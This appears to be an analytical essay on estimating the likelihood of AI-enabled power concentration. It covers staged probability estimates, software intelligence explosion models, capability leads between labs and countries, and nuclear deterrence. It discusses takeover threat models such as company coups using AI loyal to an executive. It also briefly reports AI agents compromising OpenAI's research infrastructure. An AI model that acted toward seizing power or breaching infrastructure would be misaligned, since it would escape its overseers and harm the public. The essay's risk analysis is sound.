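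Suppose there are ten routes to power concentration, each with a true chance of 1 percent. The chance that at least one happens is then at most 10 percent. An estimator who is reluctant to go below 5 percent for any route, and so gives each one 5 percent, would get a total of about 40 percent if the routes were independent and 50 percent if no two could happen together. People who argue that power concentration is likely because it could happen in so many ways often give no figures, which makes this error harder to spot.

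Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that their intuitive estimates for the series stayed too close to the probability of each single event, so they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

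It is easy to misjudge the combined probability of several events. If 90 percent of the marbles in a bag are red, and each marble goes back after it is drawn, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row is 48 percent. This is slightly worse than a coin toss, but the 90 percent makes it seem higher. If only 10 percent are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven draws is 52 percent, slightly better than a coin toss, although the 10 percent makes it seem lower.

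Other studies find similar errors but suggest that their size depends on the question. One such error, the conjunction fallacy, is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. According to *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017), it appears in at least 80 percent of judgments about some events but in very few about others. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared events with and without causal links, among other conditions, and concluded that people use different strategies to judge combinations.

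Knowing more about separate events may not stop people from overestimating the chance that they all happen. When Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience of the separate events, people's estimates for the combinations followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. If the same is true of forecasting, an expert on all five factors could still overestimate the chance that all five occur.

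People also misjudge the probability that at least one of two events will happen. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which it can never be. The participants' answers suggested that they were averaging the two probabilities. Someone who did this with a 10 percent chance of a coup by a company and a 2 percent chance of a coup by a president would put the chance of either at 6 percent, when it must be at least 10.

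These experiments don't contradict Yudkowsky, because the participants judged a combination as a whole, while he criticizes people who judge the stages separately and then multiply. The same person could overestimate the probability of a coup when it is told as a vivid story, then underestimate it after dividing the story into eight stages. A forecaster in the *Draft report* thread thinks staging works in geopolitics because it corrects overestimates. People tend to be too quick to expect a clash between two countries to lead to war, and asking how likely each further step is usually lowers their estimates.

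It is less clear how often staging makes estimates too low. Yudkowsky gave only two examples, and Kaufman disputes one of them. The experiments mostly involve simple questions with known answers, so they can't show how wrong experts are about the future of AI. The best response is to look for each error in the estimate at hand.

### Checking a staged estimate of power concentration

Suppose an estimate has four stages: an AI company gains a large capability lead, keeps its best systems secret, gets AI that is loyal to its chief executive into the army, and uses that AI to take power. If each stage has a 40 percent chance given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of all four is about 2.6 percent.

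One way to find a common cause is to imagine that all three stages have happened and ask what would best explain them. One possible explanation is weak oversight of AI companies, which would make every stage easier. Carlsmith recommends making such a cause a separate premise, then adding the probability that the stages happen without it. In this example, oversight has a 30 percent chance of being weak. Each stage has a 70 percent chance if oversight is weak and a 27 percent chance if it isn't, and the stages are otherwise independent.

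| Stage | Chance taken alone | Chance given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Large capability lead | 40% | 40% |
| Secrecy | 40% | 50% |
| Loyal AI in the army | 40% | 59% |
| Successful seizure of power | 40% | 65% |
| All four | 2.6% if independent | 7.6% |

Each stage taken alone is as likely as before, but the total is three times as high because each success makes it more likely that oversight is weak, which raises the conditional probability of the next stage. If an estimate gives roughly the same figure at every stage, as Davidson's does for its two steps of 40 percent, the reader should ask what success at the earlier stages would imply about the later ones. Sometimes the figures should fall. For example, a large lead might alarm the government and make secrecy harder to keep. The estimator should be able to explain why the figures rise or fall.

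An estimator can check for reluctance to give high probabilities by merging stages. In the original estimate, the last two stages have a joint probability of 16 percent, given the lead and the secrecy. If the estimator considers them as one event and says 35 percent, at least one figure is wrong. The lower figure may be right, since people often overestimate the probability of combined events, so the estimator has to look at the reasons behind both.

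Soares's suggestion provides another check. The estimator also lists what would have to go right for power to stay dispersed, such as rivals catching up, courts keeping their authority and soldiers refusing illegal orders, and multiplies those probabilities. If three such requirements each have a 60 percent chance, given the ones before, power has only a 22 percent chance of staying dispersed. Dispersal and concentration cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 100 percent, but 22 percent and the 7.6 percent estimate for concentration add up to only about 30. Either some of the requirements aren't necessary or some of the probabilities are too low.

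Finally, the reader can check for paths that skip a stage. For instance, a president could order the army to adopt loyal AI without any secrecy. The reader can then estimate what share of all futures with power concentration would lack at least one of the listed stages. If it is a third, the 7.6 percent covers only the other two-thirds, and the full estimate is 11.4 percent.

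## How likely a software intelligence explosion is, and how fast it would be

Weak oversight of AI companies could make every stage of a company coup more likely. A software intelligence explosion could make the other four factors more likely. Unless it stopped early, it would directly cause a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues argue that it could also let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that people with secret or privileged access to the resulting systems could threaten existing institutions. They also argue that automating state functions could eventually reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

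A software intelligence explosion is the main candidate for a common cause of the other four risk factors. If a forecaster raises its probability from 20 to 40 percent and keeps the conditional probabilities the same, the probability that all five factors occur doubles, and the marginal probabilities of the other four also rise.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when AI can do most of the work of AI research. A company can then run many copies of its best system as researchers, with the number limited by its chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one set of tests AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours.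 The estimate divides the first number by the second, and it assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

These AI researchers then look for better software, such as more efficient training methods or better training data. Each discovery speeds up the next, either by letting the company run more copies of the AI on the same chips or by making each copy more capable.

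Other technologies have similar feedback loops. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software, but that software does only a small part of designing the next chip. AI could do nearly all the work of improving AI, so each advance would speed up almost the whole process.

Several things could slow the loop down. The easiest discoveries come first, and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Shortages of chips for experiments or data for training could limit progress, and some research tasks may stay hard to automate. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however good the researchers are, although companies can improve an existing model without training one from scratch.

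### The returns to research effort

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI does all the research, the workforce grows in step with software quality. When r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the workforce. The next doubling requires twice as much work but has twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. When r is 0.5, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.4 while the work required doubles, so each doubling of effort takes 1.4 times as long as the last and progress slows. When r is 2, the workforce quadruples and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates as long as r stays above 1. Eventually r must fall below 1, because software can't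 improve forever on the same chips.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use these results to calculate how fast an explosion would be. Their equation for software quality, A, is:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ describes how much additional researchers speed up progress, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r equals λ/β. Averaging across the three areas gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

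The 17 months begin only once AI has fully automated AI research, and their length depends on the inputs. With β still at 1.01, the same equation gives a tenfold speed-up in about nine months if r is 1.9 and a little over two and a half years if r is 1.2. The figure of 1.40 for λ is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economic models usually cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. With λ at 1 and the r used for the 17-month estimate, the tenfold speed-up takes almost two years. All of these times would be short enough for a fast takeoff, so whether r is above 1 matters more than how far above it is.

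The data can't settle whether r is above 1. The 90 percent intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1, while the interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimates also use the number of published authors as a stand-in for research effort. They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher.

### Whether chips would hold research back

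Even an enormous AI workforce might be limited by the number of chips available to test its ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much useful research can be done, however many researchers there are.

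Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers:

- If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by the weight of labor in research. If labor and computing power count equally, r must be above 2.
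- If it is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

They then estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. An elasticity of 2 means that companies use 2 percent more computing power per employee when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. Their main model gave 2.58, which means that companies can easily substitute one for the other. A second model measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,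 and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

The results differ because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on chips. Depending on which price is used, this suggests either that they chose to switch to computing power as it got cheaper or that they couldn't do without large experiments even as those got more expensive.

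The evidence for either result is thin, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The main unknown is how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they predict it well, a company can test many more ideas on the same chips.

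### Efficiency and capability

The calculations above assume that AI does all AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether progress could accelerate while people still do some of the research. In the paper's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

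A software intelligence explosion needs AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and its AI workforce doesn't grow.

The model therefore has two versions of r, one for each kind of improvement, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli gets returns of 1.07, barely enough, by comparing the yearly growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5 times) with that in research staff at leading companies (about 2.4 times).

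The capability estimate uses AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes successfully 50 percent of the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software rather than to more computing power, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above 1.

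These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 200,000 times. Each time, it picked random values for six inputs from ranges that reflect the published evidence, then checked whether both returns were above 1.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
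| Neither | 7% |

The efficiency condition holds in 56 percent of draws and the capability condition in 85 percent. If they were independent, both would hold in about 48 percent. The actual figure is slightly higher because the conditions share a cause. Both returns are divided by the growth in research staff, so both are higher in draws where staff grows slowly.

The most important input is the rate of efficiency progress. Learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ widely. One, based on the falling price of getting a given score on a science test, is 3.2 times a year. Another,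 which counts only improvements that help models of any size, is about 9 percent a year.

Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it could make an explosion less likely. Two other assumptions could make the estimate too low. AI never takes over all research in the model, and AI with better research judgment than any person is treated as merely more efficient. An estimator therefore can't treat 49 percent as an upper or lower limit.

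### Estimating the probability

A software intelligence explosion can happen before a given date only if AI automates enough research in time, ideas remain easy enough to find, and a chip shortage doesn't stop the process. The last two conditions are probably positively correlated. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, and that some software advances work much better at large scale. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If past progress depended heavily on growing computing power, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, and a chip shortage would also be more likely to limit experiments.

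As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that software progress depends heavily on growing computing power. If it does, r has a 30 percent chance of being above 1, and there is a 10 percent chance of avoiding a chip shortage. If it doesn't, both chances are 90 percent. The two conditions are otherwise independent.

The chance that r is above 1 is 60 percent, and the chance of avoiding a chip shortage is 50 percent. The chance of both is 42 percent, not the 30 percent found by multiplying the two. Futures where progress depends heavily on growing computing power contribute 1.5 percentage points of that 42 percent, and the other futures contribute 40.5. If AI also has an 80 percent chance of automating enough research before the deadline, regardless of the other conditions, the chance of an explosion is about 34 percent.

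The evidence can't support a precise probability of a software intelligence explosion. The central estimates of r favor an explosion, the data on chips are mixed, and the efficiency condition is close to its threshold. A probability near zero or near 100 percent is therefore hard to defend, but reasonable people could choose 25 percent or 65 percent.

### The shape of an explosion

Taken literally, the equation used by Chan and colleagues predicts infinite progress in a finite time. All the doublings after the ninth would together take less than two months. They don't expect this to happen, and regard it as a sign that the equation eventually stops applying.

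*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains why the growth rate might level off earlier. AI improves in rounds, and Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. In an example Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no round could take less than three months, speed would eventually double every three months. It would still increase 16-fold every year, but its growth would no longer accelerate.

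Ord proves that infinite growth in a finite time is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Larger gains in each round can't make up for a minimum generation time. Such a minimum seems likely, given how long it takes to train models and build chips. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress will start at a steady human pace, accelerate as AI takes over research, continue at a much faster steady pace, and then level off. It might level off far below the limits of intelligence, for instance because the training data lack information that the AI needs.

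A software intelligence explosion could affect the balance of power even if progress eventually levelled off. The effect depends on how long the rapid progress lasts and how capable AI becomes during it. During that period, a rival a few months behind would face a wider capability gap than it would at today's pace.

The timing would be uncertain even if the average rate of progress were known. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) replaces smooth progress with separate discoveries that arrive at random times. It uses the same central values for λ and β. If each discovery doubles software quality, its formulas give an average of 19 months until progress becomes infinite in the model, with a standard deviation of about seven months. If each adds 10 percent, the average is 17 months and the standard deviation about two. A few large breakthroughs would therefore make the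 date much harder to predict than many small ones. Progress in the model never becomes infinite if there is a fixed delay between making a discovery and using it, which supports Ord's conclusion.

### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. The most recent are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

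In September, Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Chan and colleagues put the March figure at 1 percent. "Leads" means that AI does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), AI at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work but does none of it fully autonomously.

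These figures show that automation is advancing quickly, but they don't show how much faster AI is improving. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Even at 80 percent, it would finish five times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

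The figures also don't measure r. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI labor for every workday of human labor. But an AI workday may achieve much less or much more than a human one. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher also rose, but so did available computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

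Another weakness of Anthropic's figure is that Claude helps produce it. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Employee surveys aren't a reliable alternative. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed a survey Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included a small sample, the way Anthropic framed the survey, and people's difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

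In November, an outside assessment by METR measured the pace of development more directly and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the assessment was published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A doubling in pace is substantial, but an explosion requires each gain to produce the next without more chips or staff. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution hasn't reached that threshold but is probably getting close.

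### From the laboratory to the world

A software intelligence explosion would first happen inside an AI company. It would count as a fast takeoff only if AI then went far beyond human level in many fields, and there are several reasons why it might not.

The gains from a software intelligence explosion could be concentrated in a few fields. Many models of an explosion measure efficiency, and Ord notes that they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor rather than in intelligence. AI has recently improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Even unlimited computing power might not produce the same gains where results are hard to score. In biology, AI may have to learn from slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore far surpass people at AI research, mathematics and hacking long before it did so at most other things.

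The company could also slow down. After AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But a restriction on one model may not slow research as a whole. In August, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Computing power used for that class of model fell by 59 percent within a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

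Even if AI became superhuman in nearly every field, life outside the company could change slowly. Chan and colleagues list scientific experiments, supply chains for specialized materials, and regulation as possible causes of delay. New robots and weapons would also take time to build, and organizations might be slow to trust AI with important decisions. AI capabilities could therefore take off quickly without leading to automated enforcement soon afterwards.

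A company or government could use superhuman AI to break into computer systems, plan a political campaign or persuade particular officials without much else in the world changing. Slow adoption elsewhere might increase the danger, because courts, legislatures and rival organizations would have weaker AI for defense. An estimator who expects the economy to change slowly therefore has reason to lower the probability of automated enforcement given an explosion, but much less reason to lower the probability of a capability lead or secrecy.

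## When fast progress produces a large lead

Faster AI progress enlarges a company's capability lead even if its competitor stays the same number of months behind. Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same rate, but one is three months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the delay is half the doubling time, so the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's (2^0.5). If capability doubles every month, the same delay covers three doublings, and the leader's AI is 8 times as capable. In general, the ratio is 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

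If a follower is "8 times behind" in the sense that its software gets an eighth as much work out of each chip, it could make up the difference by having 8 times as many chips as the leader. But extra chips may not help if the leader's AI can also do things that the follower's can't do at all.

### Growth that accelerates

With a constant doubling time, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant too. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the ratio rises if growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps increasing. Their example has two economies on the same curve, E(t) = e^(t^n), with one ahead of the other by a time c. The leader's economy is larger by a factor of:

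R(t) = e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

If n is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at e^c. If n is 2 and c is 1, the exponent simplifies to 2t + 1, so the leader's economy is 2.7 times the size of the follower's at t = 0, about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. The ratio grows even though the follower repeats the leader's growth one unit of time later.

The units of time in this example are arbitrary. The equation for software quality from Chan and colleagues gives a rough idea of the timing. In it, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The table shows how many times better the leader's software would be than a rival's, assuming the rival starts its own explosion later, from the same level and with the same number of chips, and learns nothing from the leader.

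| Months since the leader's explosion began | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 13 |
| 17 (nine doublings) | 3.3 | 14 | 68 |

Most of the lead appears in the last few months. If the explosion fizzled after a year, even the rival seven months behind would therefore be within a factor of six of the leader.

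The delay stays the same in this calculation. If the leader's progress stopped at some limit, a rival three months behind would reach the same limit three months later. On these assumptions, an explosion makes a lead larger but doesn't make it last longer, so the leader has to use the advantage quickly or find a way to lengthen the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ways to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one, such as securing rare minerals and sites for power plants before others see their importance, filing patents on an unprecedented scale, and shaping regulation.

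### What closes the gap

Rivals learn from the leader by reading its papers, using its open-source software and hiring its staff. The leader can also learn from its rivals. American companies have adopted efficiency methods from Chinese ones, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article by a Chinese AI entrepreneur.

Someone else can independently discover even a well-kept technical secret. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of public-key cryptography, which a British intelligence agency discovered and kept secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. A good enough AI might rediscover such secrets much sooner.

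A company can also copy a rival's model by training its own on the rival model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Copying can start soon after a release. TechInformed reports that when Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

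It is less clear how much distillation helps. In July 2026, a White House adviser said that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, which leaves little time to build a model that way from scratch. Distillation also requires access to the model being copied, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best model for its own research. Copying could therefore fail just when an intelligence explosion made the gap largest.

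Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could immediately erase a lead of any size, even if the leader sold nothing. But the thief would need enough chips to run the model, and the copy would soon be out of date. If capability doubled every month, the leader's newest model would be eight times as capable as the stolen one after three months.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, spread capability most widely. If the leader releases one, everyone else catches up to that model. If a follower releases one, the other followers catch up to that follower, but the gap between that follower and the leader stays the same.

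Rivals could also start explosions of their own. If several companies are close to automating AI research, the second could begin within weeks of the first. 80,000 Hours thinks the leader might still gain a lasting advantage if its rivals start far enough behind or its first boost is large enough. In the table above, a rival one month behind trails by at most a factor of 3.3 during the first nine doublings.

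### How far behind the followers are

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag largely concern the same models. The research group Epoch AI has estimated both, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers the lag in hacking and other cyber skills. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A British government institute also studied cyber skills, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The estimates for Kimi K3 come from a pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

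| Who is behind | Date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, compared with American ones | Average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, compared with closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
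| Open-weight models, cyber skills | August 2026 | 4 to 7 | Semafor |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The two results for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes measure different things. In July, 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index came from agent tasks and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 is good at coding. Epoch AI's index estimates general capability from many tests and accounts for each test's difficulty.

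Changing the test can also change how large a lead looks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the day after Kimi K3 launched. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis redesigned its index, adding harder tasks and more private test questions. One Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. On the new version, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with a score of 47, while the leader scored 65. 祁 thinks older tests hid this gap.

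Models tend to score lower on private tests because developers can't prepare for them. CAISI's private testing put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind than DeepSeek's own report did, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The lag also varies by skill. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the best models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason, which would make sense if distillation transfers some skills better than others.

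Some estimates measure the gap in scores instead of time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, which can't be compared with a lag in months unless we know how fast scores rise. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models were 8 points behind, and the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months, but Epoch AI measured the lag at four months, which suggests that progress had recently been faster than average. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now."

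Most published estimates of the lag are backward-looking and measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. For power concentration, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level matters more. The two lags are equal if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same pace, but the second is longer if the follower improves more slowly. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its launch in April 2026. That is much longer than the backward-looking estimates because Mythos Preview was far more capable than even Kimi K3, which came out three months after it. Models that companies haven't announced could make the true gap longer still.

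The leading American companies are much closer to one another. According to 祁, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index in early December, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62. The order can change quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI developers, behind two Chinese companies. The redesign of the index may explain part of Google's rise, but Google was probably never far behind if it could go from seventh to joint second in three months. The top three were plausibly weeks or a few months apart in late 2026, with the best Chinese developers roughly four to nine months behind them.

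### A software lead and a decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is one large enough for its holder to impose its will on all its rivals, even if they resist. Better software doesn't automatically provide that, because the leader still has to turn it into weapons, money or influence. Armies can be slow to adopt new technology, a problem that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, raised with Pruet and colleagues.

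A modest lead could be enough. AI models have tended to improve at many skills at once, so the first group to pass one important threshold may be the first to pass many. Small differences can also suddenly matter. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that look good for the first several moves and go wrong only later. If only one side's AI can see far enough ahead to spot such traps, that side can set traps the other can't avoid. Chan and colleagues consider cyberspace a likely place for a modest military lead to become decisive.

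A leader might also win without fighting. 80,000 Hours describes a company or country that monopolizes the best AI, earns trillions of dollars a year and grows faster than everyone else until it owns nearly everything. Even at ordinary growth rates, growing faster for decades could produce a large gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the US economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's. But the leader would have to stay ahead for a long time, and a three-month software lead wouldn't be enough unless it produced a more durable advantage.

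### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that even a very large AI lead wouldn't let one state dominate another that has nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, they say deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet it can't force Russia to give up anything Russia considers vital.

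An attacker could try to remove this capability by destroying all the other side's weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and its forces, or shooting down its missiles. AI might help with each, for example by searching satellite images for mobile launchers or combining faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines. But seawater blocks radar, the ocean is huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, including decoys, netting over roads and recordings of submarine noise.

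One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every submarine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is about 60 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, because the detection method works on either all of the submarines or none, the chance is 95 percent. That still leaves a 1 in 20 risk of retaliation from all ten. The attacker also can't test the method against the real target beforehand, so it can't be sure that the 95 percent is right.

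Pruet and colleagues give reasons to doubt that submarines will stay hidden. If AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field will make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States would then be relying on new submarines designed for a time when detection was far harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a truly effective missile defense would let a state strike first without having to find every weapon.

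But both replies depend on hardware. Covering the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defense would take time, and rivals could see it happening and respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more worried about advances that rivals can't see, such as AI that suddenly gets much more out of intelligence a state already collects. They also think a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. They agree that there could be dangerous periods of vulnerability if AI improves faster than other states can adapt, although governments would still need time to test new systems and trust them in deciding whether to attack.

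The deterrence argument is therefore weakest when a takeoff is both fast and secret. Estimators should assign a higher probability to a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed states in that case, but still one well below the probability of a large software lead. The argument matters much less for a coup within one country, because a president or company head who seizes power at home doesn't need to disarm Russia or China, and the country's own nuclear weapons would discourage foreigners from intervening.

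### Estimating P(large lead | software explosion)

How likely fast progress is to produce a large lead depends on whose lead the estimator means, and over whom. Suppose a large lead means having software at least ten times as good as the nearest rival's. In the table of accelerating growth, the leader's advantage over a rival one month behind stays well below tenfold, while its advantage over rivals three and seven months behind exceeds tenfold by month 17. A high probability is reasonable if the leader starts several months ahead, the explosion lasts for many doublings, and rivals can't copy or steal the results. The probability should be low if several companies reach automated research within weeks of one another, if ideas leak quickly, or if the explosion stops early. A government that merged the leading companies into a single project would remove the closest rivals.

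Suppose a rival that starts at least three months behind has a 60 percent chance of ending up ten times behind, and a closer rival has a 10 percent chance. If the nearest American rival has a 30 percent chance of starting at least three months behind, the probability of a large lead over it is 25 percent. If the nearest Chinese rival has an 80 percent chance of starting that far behind, the probability is 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but evidence from late 2026 supports a higher figure for Chinese rivals than for American ones. The probability of world domination depends on the lead over foreign states. The probability of a coup by one American company also depends on whether other American companies could help the government resist.

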